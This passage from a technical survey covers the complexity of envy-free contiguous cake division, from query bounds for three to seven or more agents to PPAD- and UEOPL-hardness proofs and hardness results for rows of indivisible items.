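Four pieces with equal weights are robust up to envy of δ. After any one agent leaves, the remaining four give any k of the pieces a total weight of at least 5k/4 − 1. Agents who value all k pieces at more than δ below their favourite contribute at most k/8 in total. The other agents, who each value at least one of the k pieces within δ of their favourite, therefore contribute at least 9k/8 − 1, which is more than k − 1. Each contributes at most 1, so there are at least k of them. By Hall's theorem, the four agents can then each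 receive a different piece that they value within δ of their favourite.

Monotonicity allows the weights to be balanced one piece at a time. For hungry agents, lengthening a piece raises its weight and lowers the weights of the others. If the other three lengths are fixed, exactly one length of P4 gives it a weight of 5/4. With P4 adjusting in this way, P3 likewise has exactly one such length, and then so does P2. P1 also has a weight of 5/4, since the weights add up to 5. As P1 grows from length zero, the other three grow with it until one of the gaps closes. Letting δ shrink to zero gives exactly robust pieces.

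There is also only one such set of pieces for each anchor. Suppose that a second robust set makes k of the pieces longer and leaves the rest the same length or shorter. At least one piece can't be longer, because one side of the anchor was already full. In the first set, at least k + 1 agents had a favourite among these k pieces, as otherwise the departure of one agent could leave one of the pieces with no taker. In the second set, all of these agents strictly prefer one of the k longer pieces to any of the other pieces. That leaves at most 4 − k agents for the other 4 − k pieces, and if one of these agents leaves, some piece has no taker, so the second set isn't robust. Because the robust set is unique, the pieces move continuously with the anchor.

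As before, the anchor slides from 0 to 1. At m = 0, gap R is the whole cake and everyone prefers it. At m = 1, gap R is empty and gap L is the whole cake. At some anchor in between, no agent strictly prefers R to every other piece, but some agent has R among its favorite pieces. A hungry agent never has an empty piece among its favorites, so R is not empty and L must be. That agent takes R, and the other four share P1 to P4.

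When five agents all value the cake uniformly, at most one of the two gaps, L and R, is open at a time. For m up to 1/2, the four pieces each have length m/2, L is closed and R has length 1 − 2m. Every agent prefers R until m reaches 2/5, where all five pieces have length 1/5. At m = 1/2 both gaps are closed, and for larger m only L is open.

### Turning the proof into a protocol

Nested searches, with the anchor outermost and each of the four lengths inside the one before it, would take on the order of $\log^5(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues reduce the exponent to 3. They draw a graph that links each agent to its favourites among the four robust pieces. Robustness implies that the graph is connected, so it contains a tree that joins all the agents and pieces. An agent linked to two pieces in the tree values them equally.

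If the referee knew the tree, a trial length for P1 would determine the other lengths, which the referee could find one after another with a separate search for each. If the resulting pieces did not fit on the cake, the trial length would be too long. Otherwise it would be too short or about right. The referee doesn't know the tree but can try every possible tree, since the number of trees does not depend on ε.

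There are 32,000 possible trees for five agents and four pieces. For additive agents and an ε of 0.01, brute force needs about 4,000 queries, so the five-agent protocol as described improves on brute force only when ε is much smaller.

### Balancing the demand for three pieces

Mackenzie and Suzuki found their protocol independently. They call the five pieces L, P, U, M and R, from left to right. The protocol first makes sure that the adjacent pieces P and U have owners, and then balances the demand for L, M and R.

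Suppose the cuts at the left end of P, at the right end of U, and between M and R are in place. Each agent picks its favourite among L, M and R and makes two marks. Its P mark is where P, extended from its left end, would be worth as much as that favourite, and its U mark is where U, extended from its right end, would be worth as much. The referee wants the cut between P and U to be at both the second P mark from the left and the second U mark from the right. These two marks usually differ, so the referee moves the cut between U and M until they coincide.

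At least two agents then like P as much as their favourite among L, M and R, and at most one likes it more. The same is true of U. A short case check shows that two different agents can take P and U as their favourites among all five pieces, while each of the other three has an overall favourite among L, M and R.

Two cuts can still vary, so the remaining divisions form a square. For each division, we count how many of the three agents would take L, M and R, and subtract 1 from each count. If two would take L and one would take R, the result is (1, −1, 0). The three numbers always sum to zero, so each result is a point in a plane. At the origin, each piece has exactly one taker.

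On the left side of the square L is empty, on the right side M is empty, and on the top side R is empty. Nobody wants an empty piece, so the corresponding number is −1 on each of these sides. On the bottom side both L and M are empty, and all three agents want R. As the division goes once round the boundary of the square, the point in the plane therefore goes once round the origin. The winding number is the number of times the point goes round the origin.

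If the referee cuts the square in two, the winding numbers of the halves add up to that of the whole, so at least one half has a nonzero winding number. The referee keeps that half and repeats this until the region is tiny. The points at its corners then surround the origin, or very nearly do, so some weighted average of the corners' assignments gives each piece about one taker. Hall's theorem then gives each agent a different piece that was its favourite at one of the corners. The corners represent almost the same cuts, so little envy remains.

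Monotonicity limits how much the referee must check at each step. Along a horizontal line through the square, R stays the same, L grows and M shrinks. Each agent can therefore change its preference between any two of these pieces at most once, which gives at most fifteen changes for the five agents. Between changes, each agent has a fixed favourite among the three pieces. Since there are five agents and three pieces, some piece is the favourite of at most one agent. Whoever owns P and U, that piece never has more than one taker, so the point stays on one side of a line and cannot circle the origin. A small adjustment to the counts handles points on the line itself. The referee therefore needs to examine only the changes and the endpoints of the intervals between them.

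For monotone agents, the protocol takes on the order of $\log^3(1/\varepsilon)$ value queries, which matches the protocol of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues. For additive agents who also answer cut queries, Mackenzie and Suzuki need only on the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, with no limit on the densities. The proof assistant Lean has checked both bounds.

The same idea also improves the four-agent result. With four pieces, the two middle pieces have assured owners, which leaves two agents for the two end pieces. The possible divisions now form a curve instead of a square, and the algorithm needs at most eight searches, run one after another instead of nested. Four agents with additive valuations therefore need only on the order of log(1/ε) queries, which is the best possible, as it is for three agents.

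Neither five-agent method extends to six agents in an obvious way. In the method with an anchor, each of the four robust pieces starts at 0, m or 1. A fifth would need another fixed point, so the referee would have to search over two anchors at once. In Mackenzie and Suzuki's method, six agents would leave four pieces to balance after the first two. The demand for four pieces is a point in three-dimensional space, so a winding number in the plane would no longer be enough.

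## Three agents when more cake can be worth less

The efficient protocols for three, four and five agents assume monotone valuations, meaning that a piece never loses value by growing. Valuations of land can violate this assumption. Suppose several buyers want to divide 100 metres of land beside a road, and each can look after 40 metres. Each buyer values those metres at $1,000 apiece, but every metre beyond 40 costs $500 more in fencing and upkeep than it is worth. A 40-metre plot is then worth $40,000, an 80-metre plot $20,000 and the whole strip $10,000.

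An envy-free division still exists for these buyers. No plot is worth less than nothing, and an empty plot is worth exactly zero, so every set of cuts leaves each buyer with at least one non-empty plot among their favourites. The buyers can always name such a plot, which is all that Su's proof needs at the boundary, and their valuations are continuous, so their preferences are closed. (The heirs to the taxed estate were different, because a plot could have negative value for them.)

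Without monotone valuations, an envy-free division can also leave every agent worse off than another division would, which Gale's result rules out for monotone agents. Suppose two of these buyers cut the land at 20 metres. The division is envy-free because a 20-metre plot and an 80-metre plot are both worth $20,000, but a cut in the middle would give each buyer a plot worth $35,000.

Two agents can still use cut and choose, because the cutter can find an equal cut by repeated halving. With three agents, the shortcut for counting doors in Su's triangle fails because it relied on each agent changing favourites at most twice as one cut moves. An agent whose values rise and fall can change favourites any number of times.

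### Following a path to its end

Complexity theorists investigate whether some other method could work by giving the referee each valuation as a computer program that calculates the value of any interval. An algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of these programs and the number of digits in ε. The referee can read the programs as well as run them, so a lower bound on queries does not rule out a fast algorithm.

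The walk through Su's triangles is typical of the class PPAD, whose standard problem is End-of-Line. *Hardness of Approximate Sperner and Applications to Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Gao, Roghani and colleagues, 2024) defines this problem with two short programs, one that gives the successor of any node and one that gives its predecessor. The nodes therefore form lines and loops. The solver knows where one line starts and must find another end of a line. If each node's name has 100 binary digits, there can be about $10^{30}$ nodes, and following the line may mean visiting a large share of them.

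PPAD contains every problem that a fast algorithm can translate into End-of-Line and whose answer it can translate back. Finding an ε-envy-free contiguous division is in PPAD for any number of agents. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-Line can be translated into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues note that these include finding Nash equilibria in games and competitive equilibria in several types of market.

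PPAD-hardness does not prove that a fast algorithm is impossible, because nobody has proved that End-of-Line lacks one. Such a proof would settle whether P equals NP. Hardness also concerns the worst case, so the valuations of a particular group of buyers may be easy to handle.

Fearnley, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Unique End of Potential Line*, defined the smaller class UEOPL by adding two promises to End-of-Line. The first is that there is only one line. The second is that a third program gives each node a number, called its potential, which rises with every step along the line. A solver may also answer by showing that a promise is false, for example by finding two nodes that lie on lines and have the same potential. Because UEOPL is part of PPAD, UEOPL-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness.

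Mackenzie and Suzuki point out that neither of the two promises guarantees a fast search. Suppose each step of a long calculation needs the result of the previous one. The results form a single line, and the potential is the number of steps completed. Anyone who has a result can tell how far along the line it is, but this doesn't help them find the result halfway along, so they can't search by halving.

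Researchers often argue that UEOPL is hard because some of its problems have resisted fast algorithms for decades. Two results from late 2026 weakened this argument. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) solved simple stochastic games, in which two players and chance move a token around a graph, in only slightly more than polynomial time. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for deterministic mean-payoff games, in which the players compete over the long-run average reward along the token's route.

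These games may not be among the hardest problems in UEOPL. Fearnley and colleagues had already suggested that they were easier, because their solutions are unique without any promise. Another problem in the class is the P-matrix linear complementarity problem, where the goal is to find pairs of non-negative numbers that satisfy a system of linear equations, with at least one zero in each pair. This problem still has no polynomial-time algorithm, according to *Newton Steps are Faster for Linear Complementarity Problems* (Ma, Végh and Vladu, 2026).

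There is also evidence from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists several assumptions under which UEOPL has no fast algorithm. It also reports a result that separates UEOPL from PPAD when every program can consult the same random function. That function is enough to create hard PPAD problems, but a solver with unlimited computing power can solve any problem in UEOPL by consulting it only a modest number of times.

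### Four agents with the same valuation

Hollender and Rubinstein proved that finding an ε-envy-free division among four agents is PPAD-complete without monotonicity, even if all four have the same valuation. In their proof, as in the rest of this section, the value of an interval depends only on where it begins and ends. Earlier hardness proofs let that value depend on the whole division. With that freedom, Gao and colleagues proved PPAD-completeness even when the goal is to satisfy only three agents out of any fixed number.

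When all the agents have the same valuation, a division is envy-free only if all the pieces are equally valuable. Hollender and Rubinstein keep every interval's value close to its length, so the three cuts must be near 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The first and last pieces must have nearly the same length, so the first cut nearly determines the third. The first two cuts can still vary independently, and their positions are the coordinates of a point in a square.

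Hollender and Rubinstein draw the lines of an End-of-Line problem in this square by giving every grid point two signs. The first sign determines whether the second piece is worth slightly more or slightly less than the first. The second sign does the same for the third piece compared with the fourth. Between grid points they average the signs, and all four pieces can have equal value only where both averages are zero.

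The background has the signs (+,−) and the middle of each line has (−,+), so the two would average to zero if they touched. Strips with the signs (+,+) and (−,−) run along the sides of each line and separate the middle from the background. The two touch only where a line ends, so an equal division reveals an end of a line. The same construction shows that the number of queries needed by a referee who can only ask queries grows as a fixed power of 1/ε.

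Hollender and Rubinstein also studied agents who know their own valuations and can send each other any messages. Four agents who know that they have the same valuation need to communicate very little, since one of them can work out the cuts and announce them. In the proof, the agents therefore have different valuations. Each valuation contains all the true links of a hidden path and may contain false ones. A link is true only if it appears in all four valuations.

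To find the end of the path, the agents must exchange a number of bits that grows as a fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$. For four monotone agents, on the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits are enough.

Hollender and Rubinstein show that adding agents cannot make the problem easier, so it is also hard for five or more. This left three agents as the only open case.

### Two curves that must cross

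Three agents need only two cuts, so each possible division is a point in a triangle. Hollender and colleagues explain that this two-dimensional space does not seem to have enough room for the End-of-Line construction. In June 2026 they proved the three-agent case hard by starting from a different problem.

If a red curve inside a square runs from the bottom left corner to the top right, and a blue curve inside it runs from the top left to the bottom right, the two must cross. *The Complexity of Hex and the Jordan Curve Theorem* (Adler, Daskalakis and Demaine, 2016) introduced the problem of finding a crossing when a program gives each curve's position at any time. The curves may reach the crossing at different times, so a solution consists of one time for each curve.

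Let $R(t) = (R_1(t), R_2(t))$ be the position of the red curve at time t, and $B(t) = (B_1(t), B_2(t))$ that of the blue curve. Hollender and colleagues use the first cut, $c_1$, as the time on the red curve and the second cut, $c_2$, as the time on the blue one. When the cuts are near 1/3 and 2/3, all three agents value the pieces as follows:

$$v(0,c_1) = R_1(c_1) + R_2(c_1),$$

$$v(c_1,c_2) = R_1(c_1) + B_2(c_2),$$

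$$v(c_2,1) = B_1(c_2) + B_2(c_2).$$

Each expression uses only the cuts at the ends of its own piece, so v is a valid valuation of intervals. In an envy-free division, all three values are equal. Setting the first equal to the second cancels $R_1(c_1)$ and leaves $R_2(c_1) = B_2(c_2)$, so the two points are at the same height. Setting the second equal to the third cancels $B_2(c_2)$ and leaves $R_1(c_1) = B_1(c_2)$, so they are also the same distance across, and the curves cross there. If the division is only ε-envy-free, the two points differ by at most ε in each coordinate.

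An agent who values every interval at its length is a simple case of this construction, with two straight lines as the curves:

$$R(t) = \left(\tfrac12 - t,\; 2t - \tfrac12\right), \qquad B(t) = \left(\tfrac32 - 2t,\; t - \tfrac12\right).$$

The three expressions then give $c_1$, $c_2 - c_1$ and $1 - c_2$. With cuts at 0.34 and 0.66, the red point is (0.16, 0.18) and the blue point is (0.18, 0.16). The red point is 0.02 higher than the blue, so the left piece is worth 0.02 more than the middle one. The blue point is 0.02 further right than the red, so the right piece is also worth 0.02 more than the middle one. The lines cross at (1/6, 1/6), when the cuts are at 1/3 and 2/3.

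To hide the crossing, Hollender and colleagues replace the part of each line near that point with a copy of the given curve at a thousandth of its size. The first cut traces the whole red curve as it moves from 1/3 − 0.001 to 1/3 + 0.001. Whenever the red curve turns back towards the bottom left, the left piece loses value as it grows.

These changes are small enough to keep every interval's value within 0.016 of its length. Pieces with nearly equal values therefore have nearly equal lengths, and the cuts of any accurate enough division are within 0.023 of 1/3 and 2/3. The three expressions apply there, so a crossing can be found from the cuts. For cuts far from 1/3 and 2/3, an interval's value is its length, and interpolation over a fine grid joins the two rules continuously.

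### Why the crossing is hard to find

Hollender and colleagues then translate the single path of a UEOPL problem into two curves. The red curve runs mostly along an upper row of the square, and the blue curve mostly along a lower row. The red curve starts at the bottom, so it has to cross the lower row. It does so at the position on that row corresponding to the path's second node, where the blue curve detours and leaves a gap.

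The blue detour goes up through a gap in the red row at the first node and comes back down through another gap at the third node, where the red curve makes its own detour. The detours continue this way along the path. The last node has no detour and therefore no gap, so the detour from the node before it runs into the other curve.

A crossing therefore reveals the end of the path. A program can calculate where either curve is at a given time by looking up only one node and its neighbours, so finding where the curves cross is at least as hard as finding the end of the path.

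This makes ε-envy-free division among three agents UEOPL-hard. Whether it is also PPAD-hard is still open, and Hollender and colleagues suggest that the problem may not be complete for any class defined so far. Their bound on queries does not depend on how hard UEOPL is. If a referee can ask only for the values of intervals, the number of queries needed grows as a fixed power of 1/ε.

### The same three agents with a monotone valuation

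The three agents in this proof have the same valuation, so the difficulty does not come from disagreement between them. A single agent trying to cut the cake into three pieces it values equally would face the same problem.

The problem becomes easy if the agents are hungry and their shared valuation is monotone. Hollender and Rubinstein prove that there is then exactly one way to cut the cake into n equally valuable pieces, for any n. With three agents, the referee can choose a target value α, make the first cut where the left piece reaches α and make the second where the middle piece reaches α. If the right piece is worth more than α, the target is too low, and if it is worth less, the target is too high. Raising the target moves both cuts to the right and shrinks the right piece, so the referee can find the correct target by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

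This search needs monotonicity, as the land buyers' example shows. A plot that starts at the left end of the strip is worth $35,000 when it is either 35 or 50 metres long, so the target does not determine the first cut. Raising the target moves the shorter plot's boundary to the right but the longer plot's boundary to the left. In Hollender and colleagues' construction, the red curve twists back and forth, so the left piece can reach the same value at a huge number of possible first cuts.

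## Seven or more agents with additive valuations

The hard valuations for three agents let a piece lose value by growing. Additive valuations never do this, and efficient protocols then exist for up to five agents. Mackenzie and Suzuki proved that none exists for seven or more. For every fixed n from 7 up, there is a positive constant $c_n$ such that, once ε is small enough, any deterministic protocol needs at least

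$$c_n\,\varepsilon^{-1/3}$$

queries on some set of additive valuations. This holds even if the referee may ask both value and cut queries about any point of the cake. The densities in the hard cases stay between two positive constants that depend only on n, so the agents are hungry and a small shift of a cut changes values only a little.

### From five agents to seven

The table gives the bounds for additive valuations, ignoring constant factors. In the last column, ε is $10^{-30}$, so the base-2 logarithm of 1/ε is about 100.

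| Agents | Queries that suffice | Queries that every protocol needs | At $\varepsilon = 10^{-30}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, for an exact division | – | 2 |
| 3 | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) | 100 |
| 4 | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) | 100 |
| 5 | log²(1/ε) | log(1/ε) | 100 to 10,000 |
| 6 | 1/ε | log(1/ε) | 100 to $10^{30}$ |
| 7 or more | 1/ε | $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ | $10^{10}$ to $10^{30}$ |

Five agents whose valuations are only monotone need at most about a million value queries at this precision. For six agents, nobody has found a better protocol than brute force or a stronger lower bound than the one for three agents. Mackenzie and Suzuki's AI systems also worked on the six-agent case but did not settle it.

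The constants are large. With the values that Mackenzie and Suzuki use for seven agents, the construction applies only when ε is below about $10^{-17}$, and at ε = $10^{-30}$ it guarantees tens of thousands of queries instead of $10^{10}$. The theorem therefore describes how fast the number of queries grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, brute force needs only about 5,600 queries for seven agents.

### A path that the referee must follow

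The proof starts from a search problem. There are N layers with N points in each, and a hidden path visits one point per layer, starting from a known point in the first. Probing a point reveals whether it is on the path and, if so, its neighbours on the path. The searcher must name the last point on the path, and the number of probes needed is easy to work out.

Following the path from its start takes N−1 probes, and an adversary can ensure that no method takes fewer. If the searcher probes a point beyond the known part of the path, the adversary answers that the path misses it. If the searcher probes the end of the known part, the adversary continues the path to an untried point in the next layer. After N−2 probes, the last layer still has at least two untried points, and the path could end at any of them.

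Mackenzie and Suzuki turn the path into a red curve and a blue curve that cross only at its last point, using detours and gaps adapted from Hollender and colleagues. They also assign each of the N² points its own block of up to 24N time steps, during which each curve passes that point or makes a detour there. One probe is therefore enough to find a curve's position at any given time. The full traversal takes on the order of N³ steps.

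### Prices that nobody pays

The valuations must now be chosen so that the crossing can be found from any nearly envy-free division. In the three-agent proof all the agents had the same valuation, so it didn't matter who received which piece. Identical valuations don't work here, because when they are additive the referee can find an envy-free division by asking one agent for n−1 cuts into parts of equal value. The agents' valuations must therefore differ, and the proof has to cover every possible assignment of pieces.

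Kawase, Roy and Sanpui solved this problem a month earlier in *PPAD-Completeness of Contiguous Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Additive Valuations* (2026). They divide the cake into n slots of equal length, one for each agent. Every agent values an interval at nearly its length, so in a nearly envy-free division each piece $P_j$ must lie close to slot j. Each agent i also has small bonuses in the middle of each of two slots, its own slot i and a "next" slot π(i). The map π links all n slots in a single cycle, whose order differs from the slots' order along the cake.

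The proof then attaches a price $q_j$ to each piece. Nobody pays these prices, but they work like room prices for quasi-linear tenants. The bonuses ensure that an agent who compared value minus price would like $P_i$ and $P_{\pi(i)}$ equally and would like no other piece more:

$$v_i(P_i) - q_i = v_i(P_{\pi(i)}) - q_{\pi(i)} \ge v_i(P_j) - q_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Suppose that the division is exactly envy-free and that agent i receives $P_{\sigma(i)}$. The agent values this piece at least as much as $P_i$ and $P_{\pi(i)}$, yet its value minus price is no higher than theirs. Its price must therefore be at least as high:

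$$q_{\sigma(i)} \ge q_i \quad \text{and} \quad q_{\sigma(i)} \ge q_{\pi(i)}.$$

Summing the first inequality over all agents gives the sum of all the prices on each side, so every one of these inequalities must be an equality. Replacing $q_{\sigma(i)}$ by $q_i$ in the second inequality then gives $q_i \ge q_{\pi(i)}$, so prices never rise along the cycle. Since the cycle returns to its starting point, they never fall either. All the prices are therefore equal, regardless of which agent received which piece.

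If the division allows envy of up to η, each inequality can fail by at most η. Adding them up as before gives

$$\sum_{i} \max\{0,\; q_{\pi(i)} - q_i\} \le n\eta.$$

The left side is the sum of all the price rises around the cycle. Along the cycle from the lowest-priced piece to the highest-priced one, the rises add up to at least the difference between their prices, so all prices lie within nη of each other.

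This argument works only if each agent has two favoured slots. If an agent had a bonus only in its own slot and received the piece there, the first inequality would reduce to $q_i \ge q_i$ and there would be no second inequality.

### Two curves in seven valuations

Mackenzie and Suzuki use seven slots, arranged in the cycle 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 2, 6. Each agent favours the slot with its own number and the next slot in the cycle, so agent 1 favours slots 1 and 3, and agent 2 favours slots 2 and 6. They make the bonuses so valuable that each agent must receive one of its two favoured slots. If one agent takes its next slot, the agent displaced from that slot must do the same, and so must every other agent around the cycle. Only two assignments are therefore possible, and the prices are nearly equal in both.

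The price of a piece depends on its length, scaled by a fixed weight for its slot, plus a charge that depends on where the second and fifth cuts are. Equal prices mean that a piece with a higher charge has to be shorter. The charges therefore determine the lengths, and the lengths determine where the second and fifth cuts are, which in turn determines the charges. Let s and t be the distances of these two cuts from fixed marks on the cake. With the right weights and charges, an exactly envy-free division must satisfy

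$$s = S + \delta\,\bigl(B_1(T) - R_1(S)\bigr), \qquad t = T + \delta\,\bigl(B_2(T) - R_2(S)\bigr).$$

Here S is the number in [0,1] closest to s, and T is the number in [0,1] closest to t. The red curve is at $(R_1(S), R_2(S))$ at time S, the blue curve is at $(B_1(T), B_2(T))$ at time T, and δ is a small positive number.

If s and t both lie between 0 and 1, then s = S and t = T, so the red and blue points coincide. Neither s nor t can lie outside that range. If s were negative, for example, S would be 0 and the red curve would be at its starting point on the left edge of the square. The blue point can't be further left, so the first equation would make s at least 0, a contradiction. The starting and finishing corners of the curves rule out the other cases in the same way.

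In an ε-envy-free division, the two points can differ by a constant times ε/δ. δ can be at most about 1/N if all densities are to stay positive, because the curves cross the square many times and a larger δ would make their movements outweigh the agents' basic density of 1. The referee must locate the crossing to within about 1/N² of the square's width to identify it. An ε of about 1/N³ is therefore small enough, and a given ε allows a path with about $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ layers.

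For more than seven agents, Mackenzie and Suzuki split the first slot into n−6 slots that are consecutive both on the cake and in the cycle. This leaves the two equations unchanged. Adding agents arbitrarily might change them, since the extra agents could affect which divisions are envy-free.

With seven agents, each bonus is worth about 0.05 percent of the cake but lies on a strip so narrow that the density there is over a hundred thousand times the average. Even without such spikes, when no density exceeds $n$, a referee who asks only value queries still needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1/3}/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ of them.

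### How much one answer reveals

The argument so far shows that the referee must find the end of the path. We still need to show that each query helps only a little. This isn't obvious, because an exact real number can encode a lot of information.

A value query is the easier case. The value of an interval depends on the agent's values for the cake to the left of each endpoint, and each of these depends on at most one curve at one moment, so two probes are enough to answer the query.

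The answer to a cut query is a position on the cake, so it isn't clear in advance which part of the curve matters. Mackenzie and Suzuki first calculate an approximate answer from simplified curves that omit the detours but keep the red curve's special first section, which takes one probe at the start. The detours shift a curve so little that the true answer must lie in a short stretch of cake near the approximate one, corresponding to at most two ordinary blocks of the timetable. Probing the corresponding points reveals the true curve there and hence the exact answer.

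A protocol that makes Q queries can therefore be used to find the end of the path with at most a constant times Q probes. Finding the end takes N−1 probes, so Q must be at least of order N, which is $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$.

Randomisation doesn't help much. If the path is random, a searcher who makes q probes names the path's last point with probability at most (q+1)/(N−q). With 100 layers and 24 probes, this bound is 25/76, or just under a third. Mackenzie and Suzuki deduce that any randomised protocol that succeeds with probability at least 2/3 on every set of valuations must make on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ queries on average for some of those sets. Lean has also checked the four-agent upper bound and the deterministic lower bound for seven or more agents, but Mackenzie and Suzuki did not formalise the randomised bound.

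### Valuations that the referee can read

If the referee receives each valuation as a program instead of asking queries, an ε-envy-free division can be found in polynomial time for up to five agents with monotone valuations. Mackenzie and Suzuki show that the problem is UEOPL-hard for any fixed number of agents from seven up, even with additive valuations. They use the same seven valuations but take the two curves from the Jordan curve problem, the task of finding where two curves cross, which Hollender and colleagues proved UEOPL-hard.

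The problem is PPAD-complete for thirteen or more agents. The proof starts from the problem of finding a small square with all three colours at its corners in a huge grid, where a program assigns one of three colours to each point and the pattern on the boundary is fixed. Each colour represents a push up, right, or diagonally down and to the left. These pushes can cancel each other only where all three colours meet. In Mackenzie and Suzuki's valuations, the positions of two cuts represent the coordinates of a point in the grid, and a division can be nearly envy-free only if the pushes leave that point almost where it was.

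Looking up the colours is difficult because an additive agent's gain or loss near a cut depends only on that cut's position. The grid therefore has to be written as a single line, one row after another. A cut that points to the current row must move continuously, so it reads the wrong part of the table while it is between rows. Mackenzie and Suzuki use three pointers that change rows at different times, so at least two always read the correct rows and together outweigh the third. Two more cuts help to control the pointers, which brings the number of cuts that carry information to seven of the twelve.

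For seven to twelve agents, nobody has shown whether the problem is PPAD-hard. Lean has checked the constructions for seven and thirteen agents, including the step that turns a division back into a solution of the original problem. The check covers valuations written as circuits that add, scale and compare numbers, but not valuations computed by arbitrary fast programs.

These circuits are succinct, so a short one can describe a density with far too many breakpoints to list. Hardness for a fixed number of agents depends on this succinctness. If the input instead lists every breakpoint of a piecewise-constant density, a 2017 algorithm by Alijani and colleagues finds an exact envy-free division in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents.

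### Many agents with simple tastes

Kawase and colleagues show that explicit lists do not help if the number of agents can grow. Finding an ε-envy-free division is then PPAD-complete even if every agent's density switches between λ and 2λ at most six times, with the same λ for everyone. Finding an exact envy-free division is also PPAD-complete. ChatGPT produced the first version of the proof, which they then corrected and simplified.

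They start from threshold games, in which each player chooses a number between 0 and 1. A player prefers 1 if the numbers chosen by the players who influence it add up to less than 1/2, and 0 if they add up to more. Deligkas and colleagues had proved that finding an approximate equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete, even if at most two players influence each player.

For each player, one cut in the cake stores a number z. A strip of length 1 lies beside the cut's usual position, and z is the length of the part of the strip to the left of the cut. Each player also has a set of slots. The price of a piece is its length, plus z if the piece lies in that set.

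The bonuses make these prices work. The cycle visits all the slots in a player's set one after another. It enters the set from the slot just to the right of the player's cut and leaves it from the slot just to the left. The agents who own these two slots are the only ones who value the strip:

| Agent's own slot | Bonus in own slot | Bonus in next slot | Change in price, apart from length |
|---|---|---|---|
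| Just right of the cut | 2 + (1 − z) | 3 | z higher |
| Just left of the cut | 5/2 + z | 5/2 | z lower |
| Not beside a player's cut | 3 | 3 | none |

In every row, the next slot's extra bonus matches its extra price, so the agent likes both pieces equally at these prices. The cyclic argument then shows that all prices are nearly equal. A piece in the agent's set must therefore be about z shorter than a piece outside every set.

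Kawase and colleagues use these shorter pieces to pass numbers from one player to another. If player v influences player u, they put twelve more slots from v's set to the left of u's cut than an even spread would. Player u's cut then moves left by twelve times v's number. Adding up all such shifts gives

$$z_u = 6.5 - 12 \times (\text{sum of the numbers of the players who influence } u),$$

except that $z_u$ is 1 if the right side is above 1, and 0 if it is below 0. If the sum is 0.4, the formula gives 1.7, so $z_u$ is 1. If the sum is 0.6, it gives −0.7, so $z_u$ is 0. These are the choices that player u prefers, and an envy-free division therefore reveals an equilibrium of the game.

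A two-player game produces a cake for 288 agents, and the required ε is about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. The agents value the cake so evenly that cutting it into equal lengths leaves nobody envious by more than two millionths of its value. The hard part is reducing that envy to ε. In general, ε shrinks in proportion to $1/n^4$. For additive agents with explicit densities, the complexity remains open when ε is a constant of at most 1/4. Barman and Kulkarni's algorithm achieves an ε close to 1/4.

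This difficulty is computational. Brânzei and Nisan's brute-force method needs only about n/ε queries, on the order of $n^5$ here. The referee can learn enough about the agents from a reasonable number of questions, but may then need exponential time to search the possible divisions. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues note that this is why the query bound is compatible with the PPAD-completeness result.

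Kawase and colleagues prove that the problem remains PPAD-complete even when no two agents value the same part of the cake and each agent values all the parts it likes at the same density. The parts an agent likes can still be scattered among those the others like, while each piece has to be a single interval.

The result also holds for chores. Kawase and colleagues define an agent's cost for an interval as three times its length minus its value in the original cake, so density 1 becomes 2 and density 2 becomes 1. Pieces in an agent's set become longer instead of shorter, so the construction puts fewer of them to the left of the relevant cuts.

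### Items in a row are hard too

Contiguous divisions that are envy-free up to one good (EF1) exist for any number of agents with monotone valuations, but Igarashi's existence proof does not give a fast way to find one. Bilò and colleagues had asked how hard it is to find a contiguous division that is EF1 or envy-free up to two goods (EF2). In June 2026, *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* still listed the EF2 question as open.

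Kawase and colleagues settled both versions by turning their hard cakes into rows of items. For each agent, they choose a large number k and place k items along the cake so that the piece between neighbouring items is worth 1/k to that agent. That agent values each of these items at 1, and the other agents value them at 0. The number of an agent's items in a block, divided by k, is then within 1/k of the agent's value for the matching interval of cake.

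Suppose that removing c items from another agent's block always eliminates envy. The other block then contains at most c more of the envious agent's items than its own block does. Moving back to the cake adds an error of at most 1/k for each of the two pieces, so the agent's envy there is at most

$$\frac{c+2}{k}.$$

For EF1, where c is 1, choosing k of at least 3/ε makes the cake division ε-envy-free. A fast algorithm for EF1 would therefore solve the hard cakes quickly. For any fixed c of at least 1, finding an EFc division is PPAD-complete, even if exactly one agent values each item and all agents value the same number of items. The problem stays PPAD-complete if c grows with the number of items m, for example as the square root of m. If c is a fixed fraction of m, such as one percent, a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

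Marenco and Tetzlaff proved that an exactly envy-free division exists when exactly one agent likes each item. The same construction with c = 0 shows that finding such a division is PPAD-hard.

In these results, the algorithm can choose which agent gets which block. If the agents' order along the row is fixed in advance, an EF1 division may not exist, and Kawase and colleagues showed in earlier work that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

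Finding an EF1 division is just as hard for a row of chores as for a row of goods. An early version of *Approximately Envy-free and Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Items for Non-monotone Valuations* conjectured that the problem is complete for PLS, a class of problems that can be solved by repeated local improvements. The published version conjectured PPAD-completeness instead, and Kawase and colleagues proved this for both goods and chores when agents have additive valuations.

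## Restrictions on valuations that make contiguous division tractable

Contiguous division can be hard even when agents value every part of the cake almost equally, as they do in Kawase and colleagues' hard instances. The restrictions that help limit either how much the agents differ from one another or the shape of each agent's density. All the restrictions below assume additive valuations.

| Restriction | Guarantee | Number of agents |
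|---|---|---|
| All valuations are the same | Exact | Any |
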